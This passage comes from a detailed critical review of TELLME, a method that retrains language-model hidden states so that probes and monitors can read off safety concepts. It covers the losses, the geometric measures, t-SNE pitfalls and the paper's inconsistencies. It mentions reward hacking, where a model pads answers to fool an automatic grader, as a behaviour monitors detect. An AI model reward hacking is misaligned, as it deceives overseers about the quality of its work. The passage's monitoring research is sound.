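where w is a weight. The sum over Cᵢᵢ gathers, because the correlation reaches 1 only if both texts in a pair agree on coordinate i. Correlation also requires some variation, so a constant vector for every text would not lower this sum. The other sum makes different coordinates carry different information. Neither pushes one concept away from another, so separation arises only as a side effect, when coordinates vary between pairs.

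This loss is poorly suited to small sets of labelled concepts. If hidden states depended only on which of six concepts a text was about, at most five coordinates could vary without being correlated with one another, but a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. The two sums therefore cannot both be small. Chen and colleagues compared all five losses on safety data and found that InfoNCE, which their own method uses, had the best average rank.

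### TELLME step by step

Chen and colleagues first posted this method in February 2025 as SEER and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 as TELLME. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw B concepts and two texts about each. In the mathematics version, the concepts are seven branches such as algebra and number theory, with 740 training problems per branch.
2. Run the texts through the model and take the last token's hidden state at a layer about 80% of the way up. Divide it by its length, so that multiplying two hidden states together gives their cosine.
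3. Compute InfoNCE. The first text of each pair is the anchor, the second is its partner, and the second texts of the other pairs are the negatives.
4. Draw B ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and measure how far their hidden states at that layer have moved from those of the original model.
5. Compare the new model's next-token probabilities with the original model's on the first text of each pair.
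6. Add up the results and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

In their monitoring experiments, Chen and colleagues apply the contrastive loss at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer, then average the two. They do not report the batch size, which determines the number of negatives. If the concepts in a batch are all different, the number of concepts limits the number of negatives, so a model that learns only to tell safe texts from harmful ones has a single negative per anchor.

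The adjustment uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adapts a large model by training relatively few numbers. LoRA freezes each large table of weights W and trains a correction UV, so that the model computes with W + UV. In TELLME, U has only 16 columns and V only 16 rows, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table has 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the table itself. In total, Chen and colleagues train about 42 million numbers, out of the billions in the model. But the corrections apply to every input, so training them to regroup texts about violence also changes how the model handles a recipe.

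The retain loss limits that damage. The full objective is

L = L_InfoNCE + λ L_retain,

L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖ + α · KL(π_new ‖ π_old),

with averages over the texts in the batch. The distance term compares hidden states on the ordinary conversations. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares next-token probabilities on the concept texts themselves. For one position it is

KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = Σᵥ π_new(v) log [π_new(v) / π_old(v)],

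where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the original model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "15" a probability of 0.1. If training changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the KL term is 0.012. If it changes them to 0.5 each, the term is 0.51.

Both the SEER and the TELLME papers print a minus sign before the KL term, which must be a misprint. Training lowers the total, so subtracting KL would reward the model for drifting from its original answers, and the total could fall without limit, as it does in RepBend. Chen and colleagues call the term a penalty, and their overview diagram in the SEER paper marks it with a downward arrow. Their results make sense only with a plus sign, because models trained with the term keep their abilities far better than those trained without it. Simko and colleagues add a similar KL term with a plus sign, and *Memory-Retaining Finetuning via Distillation*, a method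 from Apple, adds one to keep a model's predictions close to those it made before retraining.

Chen and colleagues are less consistent about the other settings. The temperature is 0.1 in their description and 0.07 in their list of settings. The weight λ is 10 in that list, but 0.1 in the SEER paper. They report that the exact values hardly matter, since accuracy in recognising safety risks stayed between 79.3% and 80.2% as λ went from 0.01 to 0.5. That range does not include 10, and the test covers only safety concepts, for which the retain loss matters least.

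### What the retain loss protects

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the retain loss and tested Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and AGIEval (questions from human exams). They did this for three sets of concepts, training a separate model each time. The knowledge concepts are subject areas such as biology and psychology, with texts taken from MMLU itself.

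| Concepts | Retain loss | GSM8K | MMLU | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 84.5 | 69.4 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | Full | 82.2 | 69.2 | 46.4 |
| Mathematics | Distance term only | 17.1 | 64.8 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics | None | 2.9 | 61.4 | 35.0 |
| Knowledge | Full | 82.0 | 68.9 | 46.5 |
| Knowledge | Distance term only | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge | None | 0.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
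| Safety | Full | 82.6 | 68.6 | 46.2 |
| Safety | Distance term only | 83.1 | 68.5 | 45.6 |
| Safety | None | 82.3 | 67.8 | 44.7 |

When the concept set is mathematics, dropping the KL term lowers the GSM8K score from 82.2 to 17.1. When the concepts are about safety, dropping it does not lower the GSM8K score and lowers scores on the other two benchmarks by less than a point. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks testing mathematics and general knowledge but almost nothing related to safety.

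Judging by the losses, the overlap may do harm because InfoNCE pulls together hidden states that need to differ. Two algebra problems with the answers 12 and 15, for example, need different hidden states at the last token, where the answer begins, but InfoNCE rewards the model for making them the same. The distance term cannot prevent this because it covers ordinary conversations, not algebra problems. Only the KL term requires the model to keep giving each problem its own answer.

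The KL term can also adjust the layers above the target layer. InfoNCE and the distance term cannot, because they depend only on the layers up to the target layer. Without the KL term, the upper layers receive rearranged hidden states but cannot adapt to them. With safety concepts, this affects questions about crime or privacy, but a word problem about apples is far enough from the retrained texts to be unaffected.

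The damage also depends on the benchmark. In the mathematics version without KL, MMLU fell only from 69.2 to 64.8 while GSM8K collapsed. An MMLU answer is a single letter, whereas a GSM8K answer usually takes several steps of arithmetic, any of which can go wrong. In the knowledge version without KL, MMLU fell to 5.8, well below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

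Chen and colleagues also trained the mathematics version at target layers from 20% to 90% of the way up the model. MMLU stayed between 67.8 and 69.3, against 69.3 for the original model, and they conclude that the retain loss works at any depth. But MMLU had barely fallen when damage to the model sharply lowered its GSM8K score, so GSM8K scores for each layer would better support that conclusion.

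In their ablation, Chen and colleagues never ran the KL term without the distance term, so it is unclear whether KL would be enough by itself. The distance term alone raised the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 2.9 to 17.1, but had almost no effect on knowledge.

Even the full method lowers Llama's GSM8K score by about two points. The two goals conflict, and the KL term only penalises the changes InfoNCE makes to the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues set α, the weight on the KL term, to zero when they want the separation to change the model's answers, as in training against harmful content, because the KL term would preserve the old answers.

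### Why the training needs labels

All these losses require someone to decide which examples belong together. In image training, this can be done without labels. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* describes the usual method, in which an image and an altered copy of it form a positive pair. Whoever chooses the alterations still decides which differences the model should ignore. For concepts such as violence or algebra, it is hard to think of an alteration that changes everything except the concept, so Chen and colleagues use labels.

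It would be convenient if a method could find the concepts in unlabelled text. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data. Suppose two hidden variables shape a text, z₁ for how violent it is and z₂ for how formal it is, and that they are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define

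a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Since z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from a and b, a process that starts from a and b can generate the same texts with the same frequencies. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the texts alone which pair of variables is the real one, however many texts they collect. But changing only violence changes both a and b, so a model that has learned a and b has mixed the two concepts together.

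Bell curves make the example easy because rotating them doesn't change their distribution, but the theorem covers any two or more independent variables whose values follow a density. There are infinitely many ways to mix such variables that leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. Locatello and colleagues expect the result to extend to variables that are not independent, but they did not prove it.

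Unsupervised methods may still work despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method's built-in preferences match, by design or by chance. Locatello and colleagues tested this on simple images, such as shapes that vary in size and position. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. The random start and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels, even when they carried good settings over from one dataset to another.

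In the same study, most of the methods penalised correlations between the coordinates of a randomly sampled representation, and those correlations fell as the penalty grew. But researchers normally use the average representation instead of a sample, and for most methods the correlations between its coordinates rose. Any training objective can have this problem, where training reduces the loss without producing the property researchers want.

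Labels distinguish between the two pairs of variables. In a collection of equally violent texts, z₁ is constant while a and b both vary, which identifies z₁ as the violence variable. The collection does not help identify z₂, or the variable for any other concept that nobody has labelled.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, worked out how many datasets are enough to recover a given set of concepts. They treat a concept as a direction along which texts vary in how strongly they express it. They use one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones, each favouring texts that express one or more concepts at particular strengths. To recover n concepts, n + 1 filtered datasets and the unfiltered one are typically enough. If 1,000 hidden variables shape the data and only five concepts matter, seven datasets are enough, whereas most earlier results would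 require about 1,000. An older style of proof would require eleven for the same setting.

The proof works by comparing each filtered dataset with the unfiltered one. Suppose a filter favours strength b of a concept and makes bell-curve errors with variance v. Then a text with strength t is more common in the filtered set by a factor whose logarithm is

−t²/(2v) + bt/v + constant.

Comparing filtered with unfiltered data cancels out the unknown distribution of ordinary texts, leaving only a term that depends on the concept. Several such comparisons yield equations that determine every concept's strength, except for its zero point and unit of measurement. In practice, Rajendran and colleagues train a classifier to tell filtered from unfiltered data, which is another form of contrastive learning. On artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered strengths accounted for 94 to 99% of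 the variation in the true ones.

The guarantee holds only if the process that turns hidden variables into data loses no information, the filtering errors follow a bell curve, and the datasets are varied enough. In particular, for every two concepts, some dataset must filter on one and not the other. If every collection of violent texts is also a collection of discriminatory ones, and the reverse, no amount of data will separate the two concepts. Rajendran and colleagues do not show that language models meet these conditions. They assume that large-scale training has already arranged concepts as directions.

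The theorem does not cover TELLME. If each of TELLME's seven branches of mathematics counts as one concept, the theorem requires eight filtered datasets and an unfiltered one, but TELLME has seven datasets, each with a single label. Chen and colleagues want hidden states to follow the labels and do not try to recover the variables behind them, so this does not make TELLME's regions wrong.

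## How is the separation measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers have to summarise thousands of hidden states in a few numbers to tell whether training has gathered each concept's examples and separated different concepts. Chen and colleagues use five measures, which they describe in words, citing the works that define them. The formulas below are therefore the usual ones.

### Measures of compactness

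Coding rate and effective rank should both fall as hidden states become more compact. To compute them, take a set of hidden states with d numbers each and find the direction along which they extend furthest, then the furthest direction at right angles to it, and so on. Let λᵢ be the average squared length of the states along the i-th direction. The coding rate is

R = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + d λᵢ / ε²),

which is roughly the amount of information needed to record one hidden state with an error of size ε. The effective rank is

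exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ,

which is roughly the number of directions that the states use. (Some versions start from the square roots of the λᵢ.) If the states extend equally in 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If one direction accounts for 90% of the total and another for 10%, it is 1.4.

The two measures can react very differently to the same change. Suppose hidden states of length 1 with 4,096 numbers are spread equally across 100 directions, and training then concentrates 80% of the spread in five of them. With ε² = 0.5, the effective rank falls from 100 to 15, but the coding rate falls only from 221 to 156. The coding rate falls less because its logarithm gives every occupied direction some weight, including the 95 that now hold little.

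This example also shows a weakness of effective rank as a measure of compactness. If six concepts move apart along five directions, those directions dominate, and the effective rank of all the states together falls even if each concept is as spread out as before. Chen and colleagues treat effective rank as a measure of compression within concepts, but they define it on the "inter-class representations", which suggests that they pool the concepts.

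### Measures of separation

The other three measures should rise as concepts move apart. The average distance is the straight-line distance |a − b| between hidden states a and b of different concepts, averaged over pairs. The average angle is the cosine similarity converted to degrees, arccos(cos(a, b)), averaged the same way. The descriptions don't make clear whether a and b are single hidden states or the means of two concepts.

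The Hausdorff distance compares two whole sets of states. For every state in A, find the nearest state in B, and keep the largest of these distances. Do the same from B to A, and take the larger of the two results:

H(A, B) = max( maxₐ min_b |a − b|, max_b minₐ |a − b| ).

A single outlier can determine the Hausdorff distance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with A at (1, ±4) and B at (3, ±4), the distance is 2. Moving only A's upper state to (1, 40) raises it to about 36, although the two concepts are no easier to tell apart.

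The measures also differ in how they respond when every hidden state doubles in length, a change that leaves the arrangement the same.

| Measure | Meant to show | Better when | If all states double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rate | Compactness | Lower | Rises |
| Effective rank | Compactness | Lower | Stays the same |
| Average distance | Separation | Higher | Doubles |
| Average angle | Separation | Higher | Stays the same |
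| Hausdorff distance | Separation | Higher | Doubles |

The length of the states also doesn't affect the coding rate if researchers first divide each state by its length, and Chen and colleagues probably did. Before training, the average distance on safety data was 27 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, but the coding rates were similar, at 456 and 409. With raw states, a tenfold difference in length could raise the coding rate by as much as 2.3 for each direction in use. There are probably hundreds of these directions, so the rates could have differed by hundreds.

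None of the five measures divides the gap between concepts by the spread within them. The silhouette score does. For one state, let a be its average distance to the other states of its own concept and b its average distance to the states of the nearest other concept. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on scale. In the two-dimensional example, a is 8 and b is 5.12, so every state scores −0.36. The average distance between the concepts, 5.12, gives no hint that the states of each concept lie even further from one another.

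### Results on safety data

The safety data has six concepts, one for safe answers and five for kinds of harmful answer, such as violence and privacy violation. Chen and colleagues measured the hidden states of four models before and after training.

| Model | Coding rate | Effective rank | Average distance | Average angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 442 → 415 | 102 → 28 | 12.1 → 42.5 | 29.5° → 74.3° |
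| Qwen2.5-7B | 456 → 420 | 160 → 34 | 161 → 279 | 68.9° → 76.1° |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 409 → 400 | 118 → 20 | 6.0 → 40.0 | 24.5° → 77.3° |
| Gemma2-9B | 443 → 394 | 94 → 26 | 68.5 → 728 | 11.5° → 76.7° |

Training moved all the measures in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. In Llama, the effective rank fell by 72% and the coding rate by 6%. In Qwen, the effective rank fell by almost four-fifths, but the angle between concepts hardly changed because they were already far apart in direction.

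The angles are the easiest results to interpret. They started between 11 and 69 degrees and ended between 74 and 77, as expected from a loss that rewards only differences in direction and is near its minimum at right angles. But part of this gain may be possible without training. The angles must have been measured from the origin, because six concepts can't all lie within 30 degrees of one another when seen from their common centre. If all the states share one large component, subtracting the average state would be enough to widen the angles. A comparison with that baseline would show how much training adds.

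Chen and colleagues show how training changed the angles for one text, a question about how to find information on someone, with an answer that helps. Its correct category is privacy violation. Before training, its similarity was 0.96 to the safe examples and 0.94 to the privacy examples, so nearest-mean classification labelled it safe. After training, its similarity was 0.54 to the safe examples and 0.98 to the privacy examples.

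A concept's k-variance is more direct evidence of compactness than effective rank. It measures how far apart two random groups of the concept's hidden states typically are when matched to each other, so it reflects only the spread within that concept. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated k-variance for the safe and harmful concepts in Llama fell from 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

The Hausdorff results are less reliable. For Llama on safety data, the Hausdorff distance rises from 2.68 to 5.74 in the SEER paper and from 9.92 to 39.27 in the later TELLME paper, though the other four measures are identical in both. SEER's 5.74 is hard to reconcile with those measures, because it would put every state of one concept within 5.74 of some state of another, which is impossible for compact concepts 42.5 apart. The TELLME values are plausible, but that paper still reports an average gain of 139.2%,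 which matches the SEER values. Its own values imply a gain of about 340%.

### Where distance and angle disagree

The SEER paper also covers seven branches of mathematics and seven subject areas, which makes twelve combinations of model and concept set. The angle rose in eleven of them. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, where the average distance rose from 122 to 249 but the angle fell from 65 to 26 degrees, so the two measures disagree about whether training separated the branches.

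Both can be true if the hidden states became longer. Two vectors of length r at an angle θ are 2r sin(θ/2) apart, so the lengths would have to grow about fivefold to give these figures. InfoNCE doesn't prevent this, because it compares only directions. But it should have prevented the fall in angle. With one pair from each branch in a batch and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is at least 1.2 when the branches are 26 degrees apart, even if all states of the same branch coincide. At 84 degrees, which Llama reached, the minimum is below 0.001.

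Either training failed for Qwen on mathematics or the reported fall in its angle is wrong. The fall is not a typesetting error in the table, because the average gain in angle that Chen and colleagues report, 109.6%, can be reproduced only by including it. A measurement error is possible. Llama and Mistral have the same original angle on mathematics, 38.74 degrees, which looks like a copying mistake.

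The gains behind that average are also uneven. Gemma's gain on safety data is 568%, while the gains for subject areas are between 11 and 30%, because those concepts were already 62 to 77 degrees apart.

The two measures of compactness disagree as well. For Gemma2-9B on mathematics, the coding rate fell from 448 to 426, but the effective rank rose from 16.5 to 19.4.

### Comparing the five losses

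Chen and colleagues trained on the six safety concepts with each of the five losses described earlier, then tested how well nearest-mean reading and a linear probe recognised the concepts. Random guessing would get 16.7% right.

| Loss | Linear probe | Nearest mean | Effective rank | Coding rate | Angle | Distance | Hausdorff | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | 45.3% | 43.3% | 97.1 | 194 | 6° | 1.5 | 0.3 | 4.14 |
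| Triplet | 80.3% | 78.9% | 121.9 | 384 | 22° | 18.7 | 5.2 | 3.17 |
| Barlow Twins | 67.9% | 57.7% | 8.1 | 184 | 26° | 228 | 25.2 | 3.14 |
| NT-Xent | 78.9% | 78.4% | 18.5 | 369 | 62° | 255 | 35.4 | 2.32 |
| InfoNCE | 79.3% | 79.1% | 26.2 | 409 | 76° | 283 | 38.4 | 2.21 |

These figures are probably averages over the four models, since the InfoNCE results for each model average close to the last row. If so, the distance column mostly describes Gemma, which accounts for two-thirds of the total because its hidden states are much longer.

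InfoNCE leads in average rank partly because distance, angle and Hausdorff distance put the five losses in the same order, so the average counts that order three times. The linear probe was most accurate with triplet loss, but its accuracy was only one percentage point higher than with InfoNCE, or about 12 of the 1,200 test examples.

Compactness is not enough for a probe to read concepts accurately. Barlow Twins gives the lowest coding rate and by far the lowest effective rank, but the probe is only 67.9% accurate. The Barlow Twins loss has no negative pairs, so compact concepts can overlap. The 2006 contrastive loss is a more extreme case. Its coding rate is the second lowest, but its concepts are only 6 degrees apart, and the probe fails on more than half of the examples.

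The triplet loss results show that compactness is not necessary for good probe accuracy either. Triplet loss has the highest effective rank, yet its probe accuracy is as good as any. Its concepts are not far apart by the usual measures, with the second-smallest distance and angle. Barlow Twins has a larger angle and twelve times the distance. The relative margin that triplet loss enforces is apparently enough for accurate probing.

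Chen and colleagues do have a theoretical reason to expect that compactness helps. They use a theorem that Chuang and colleagues proved in 2021, which limits the error of a classifier on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ M + (L/τ) V + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where M is the share of the n training examples that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by a margin of at most τ, V is the average k-variance of the concepts, and L limits how fast the margin can change as a hidden state moves. More compact concepts reduce V. But if compact concepts overlap, M is large, which fits the results for Barlow Twins. And since the theorem gives only an upper limit, a large V does not force the error to be large, which fits triplet loss.

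The drop in effective rank is also a poor predictor of the gain in accuracy. With Llama on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, effective rank fell from 37.2 to 15.0 and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.8%. On SiQA, a test of social common sense, effective rank fell much further, from 67.3 to 10.4, but accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 80.2%.

It isn't even settled that a low effective rank is good. Skean and colleagues regard varied hidden states as a strength, and they derive the relation

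log N − L_InfoNCE ≤ H,

where N is the number of candidates in the InfoNCE comparison and H is the entropy of the hidden states, the quantity whose exponential is the effective rank. A low loss therefore requires a high entropy. The two views are compatible because N differs. When every text is its own class, N can be in the thousands and the states must use many directions. With one pair for each of six concepts, an effective rank of six is enough even at zero loss. A model that has to answer questions about its texts still needs the other directions.

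### What a t-SNE plot can show

Chen and colleagues also present t-SNE plots from before and after training as verification that the concepts are disentangled. In these plots every text is a dot on a flat map, coloured by concept. The method first calculates, for each hidden state xᵢ, how strongly every other state counts as its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−|xⱼ − xᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xₖ − xᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²),

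where k runs over all states except xᵢ itself. It chooses σᵢ so that each state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets. Then it moves the dots until neighbour relations on the map match these as closely as possible.

The t-SNE formula gives the same result if every squared distance grows by the same constant C, because the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Suppose that states of the same concept are 1 apart and states of different concepts are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes these distances 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.004, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. This change is realistic for hidden states, because it happens when each text has an equally large component of its own, at right angles to those of the other texts.

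Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to show that any plot with well-separated clusters can also come from data whose clusters barely separate. When they changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most 1%, the resulting plots looked completely different. Plots can also understate separation. In a test on 2,225 BBC news articles, which cluster into five topics, adding 220 specially placed points halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot.

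t-SNE can hide outliers, which is the worst failure for a monitor that has to notice unusual texts. Bergam and colleagues prove that a finished t-SNE map cannot place one point further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the remaining points, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice, t-SNE often places outliers inside a cluster. On a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds apart.

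The plots still carry some information. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. The altered data sets with weak clusters also keep the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours. If the concepts overlap on a plot before training and form separate groups afterwards, that is reasonable evidence that a hidden state's nearest neighbours now tend to share its label, but the width of the gaps between groups is not evidence of how far apart the concepts are.

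## Does the training make concepts easier to read off?

Geometric measures give only a rough idea of how often a monitor will identify the right concept, so Chen and colleagues tested monitors directly in the 2026 paper. They applied TELLME to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared accuracy on three recognition tasks before and after training.

### The tasks and the readers

Two of the tasks use BeaverTails, a public collection of question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. In the multi-risk task, a reader assigns each pair to one of the six safety concepts described earlier: safe, discrimination, unethical behaviour, privacy violation, sexual content or violence. Each concept has 1,600 training pairs and 200 test pairs. The safe-or-harmful task has two categories, each with 8,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs.

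The remaining task is to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring method instead of doing the job, for example by padding an answer with repetition to get a higher score from an automatic grader. The examples come from School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and four co-authors. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 400 examples.

Nearest-mean reading and a linear probe both use hidden states from the layer that TELLME trains. Chen and colleagues also used each model as its own judge. They gave the model a question-and-answer pair and told it to write "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the multi-risk task by the category. This tests whether separating the hidden states better also improves the model's written answers.

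| Model | Task | Nearest mean (%) | Linear probe (%) | Model as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multi-risk | 59.2 → 73.0 | 77.8 → 78.8 | 56.1 → 61.5 |
| Llama | Safe or harmful | 73.4 → 82.5 | 82.9 → 84.6 | 71.6 → 76.9 |
| Llama | Reward hacking | 76.5 → 89.0 | 92.8 → 96.3 | 87.8 → 88.5 |
| Mistral | Multi-risk | 59.1 → 79.0 | 75.0 → 80.1 | 36.7 → 22.8 |
| Mistral | Safe or harmful | 75.4 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 84.5 | 63.7 → 65.0 |
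| Mistral | Reward hacking | 67.5 → 99.0 | 86.0 → 99.0 | 56.3 → 63.0 |
| Qwen | Multi-risk | 54.2 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 79.1 | 52.3 → 54.4 |
| Qwen | Safe or harmful | 73.1 → 82.5 | 75.3 → 83.8 | 71.6 → 72.7 |
| Qwen | Reward hacking | 80.5 → 91.3 | 83.3 → 96.3 | 80.5 → 82.0 |
| Average | | 68.8 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 86.9 | 64.1 → 65.2 |

### Where the gain lies

Nearest-mean reading, the crudest reader, improved by almost 15 points on average, the linear probe by 5.6 and the judge by 1.1. This would be expected if most of the information was already in the hidden states but poorly arranged, since a probe could still find it there. Training narrowed the gap between nearest-mean reading and the probe from 12.5 points to 3.4.

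This is clearest in Llama's multi-risk results, where nearest-mean accuracy rose by 13.8 points but probe accuracy rose by only one, a gain small enough to be chance.

Training TELLME requires labelled examples, which could instead be used to fit a probe to the original model. Fitting a probe takes far less computing than TELLME, which needed about eight hours on four GPUs. In four of the nine combinations of model and task, including all three for Llama, a probe on the original model was more accurate than nearest-mean reading on the retrained one. Correcting for the spread of the hidden states may also improve nearest-mean reading without retraining. Sadeghi and Becker used this correction to greatly improve readings along the difference between means. Chen and colleagues do not report testing it, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gain requires retraining.

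Still, a probe on the retrained model was the most accurate probe in all nine combinations. The largest gains were on reward hacking, where probe accuracy rose by 13 points in both Mistral and Qwen. On Mistral, the probe and nearest-mean reading both reached 99.0%, or about four mistakes in 400. These examples may be unusually easy, because the judge's instructions describe reward hacking as excessive verbosity, gibberish, repetition or irrelevant text, and a reader could notice much of that from the surface of an answer.

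The choice of layer makes little difference. On the multi-risk task with Llama, training made both the probe and the nearest-mean classifier more accurate at every depth tested, from 20% to 90% of the way up the model. Chen and colleagues also trained layers at 30%, 50% and 80% depth together. This raised probe accuracy on the multi-risk task from 78.8% to 80.3%, but lowered nearest-mean accuracy on the other two tasks by more than two percentage points each.

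Chen and colleagues argue that the training separates behaviours and not just words. In their example, the distance between the hidden states of a refusal containing the word "violence" and a harmful answer describing a violent act grew from 9.37 to 15.17. One pair is weak evidence. They also don't specify the model, and if it was Llama, the average distance between concepts grew far more than the distance between this pair.

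### Mistral as its own judge

On the multi-risk task, Mistral's accuracy as a judge fell from 36.7% to 22.8%, not far above guessing. Without this result, the average gain in judging would be 3.0 points instead of 1.1.

The drop may not be specific to TELLME. Chen and colleagues also inserted five other networks into Mistral, one at a time, that each rewrite the hidden state at one layer while the model runs. All five lowered the same score, to between 16.7% and 23.0%. A judge that always gives the same answer would score 16.7%. Mistral was already a poor judge on this task, and almost any change to the hidden state at that layer seems enough to ruin its answers.

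Mistral's hidden states probably did contain the information needed to classify the pairs. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral for this task in the 2025 paper, it reached 83.0% on the six categories. Mistral therefore seems to have difficulty turning that information into the right written category, and rearranging one layer does not solve that.

### Why the 2025 results look different

The 2025 paper gives very different probe accuracies for the same models and the same two BeaverTails tasks.

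| Model | Task | Probe in the 2025 paper (%) | Probe in the 2026 paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multi-risk | 78.3 → 90.8 | 77.8 → 78.8 |
| Llama | Safe or harmful | 82.2 → 91.4 | 82.9 → 84.6 |
| Mistral | Multi-risk | 72.5 → 90.8 | 75.0 → 80.1 |
| Mistral | Safe or harmful | 78.8 → 90.0 | 81.3 → 84.5 |
| Qwen | Multi-risk | 93.1 → 91.9 | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Qwen | Safe or harmful | 91.2 → 82.1 | 75.3 → 83.8 |

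In the 2025 figures, training greatly improved the probe's accuracy on Llama and Mistral but reduced it on Qwen. In the 2026 figures, training improved accuracy slightly almost everywhere. On the safe-or-harmful task, Qwen's accuracy before training was 16 points lower in the 2026 paper than in the 2025 paper, which turned a nine-point loss into a gain of more than eight points.

Chen and colleagues changed the training between the two versions. In 2025 they applied the contrastive loss only at the end of the answer, instead of at the end of both the question and the answer, and used a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0002. The listed temperature and retain-loss weight also differ, but the amounts of data are the same.

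These changes may explain the different results after training, but they can't explain the different baselines, because the baseline probe reads the original model. Something about the probe must have changed too, such as the token it reads, how Chen and colleagues fitted it or the examples they tested it on. Neither paper explains the difference.

Chen and colleagues seem to have measured probe accuracy in two ways in 2025 and later kept the one that gives lower scores. The main results of the 2025 paper put probe accuracy on the multi-risk task at 90.8 to 91.9% with InfoNCE, but an appendix comparing five losses gives 79.3% for the same loss and task. The three multi-risk results in the 2026 paper also average 79.3%. The 2026 figures are safer to use, and they make the case for retraining much weaker. For instance, Llama's gain on the multi-risk task fell from 12.5 points in the 2025 paper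 to one point in the 2026 paper.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Other methods leave the model unchanged and look for structure in its existing hidden states. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state h as a short list of active features and then rebuilds it:

z = top-k(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here top-k keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and training adjusts the weights so that ĥ is close to h. Chen and colleagues used 32 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers (131,072 for Llama) and kept 128 active. Since so few features can be active at once, each has to capture something that recurs across texts, which researchers hope will be a concept people recognise. A transcoder has a similar design but predicts a later state from an earlier one. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path between the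 two.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well individual features distinguish labelled concepts. For each feature they compared the distributions of its values on k concepts:

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k ),

where fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of these distributions and H is entropy. D is 0 if the feature behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. On four categories of news article, the average for the single numbers in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states was 0.366. It was 0.650 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. The score also rose on the other four datasets.

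Part of this rise may come from the scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score to any feature that is active for only one concept. Autoencoders have many rarely active features, and even a feature that is active on only a handful of words can get this score.

Their second test, which does not have this weakness, was to suppress one concept while leaving the others intact. They multiplied each feature's value x by 1 − p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that such a value comes from the target concept c. If a value is twice as common for the target as for the only other concept, the method cuts it to a third. This was more precise on autoencoder features than on the model's own numbers in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching features off completely was more precise in only 19 of 40, so many features still carry more than one concept.

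In Chen and colleagues' experiments, autoencoders and transcoders hardly changed nearest-mean scores, which all stayed within about three points of the original model's. This would be unsurprising if the nearest-mean reader used the rebuilt hidden state ĥ, because training makes ĥ resemble the original state h, including its poor arrangement of concepts.

The probe results are more informative. On Qwen, the best autoencoder raised probe accuracy from 75.3% to 82.7% on the safe-or-harmful task and from 83.3% to 92.8% on reward hacking. An autoencoder computes its output from the hidden state alone, so it cannot add information, and the original probe must have failed to use information that was already there. TELLME beat the best autoencoder on Qwen by only 1.1 points on the first task and 3.5 on the second, so most of its apparent gain there doesn't require changing the model. Its lead averages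 about 2.5 points over all models and tasks, and is largest for reward hacking on Mistral, where the best autoencoder reached 91.3% and TELLME 99.0%.

### How fair is the comparison?

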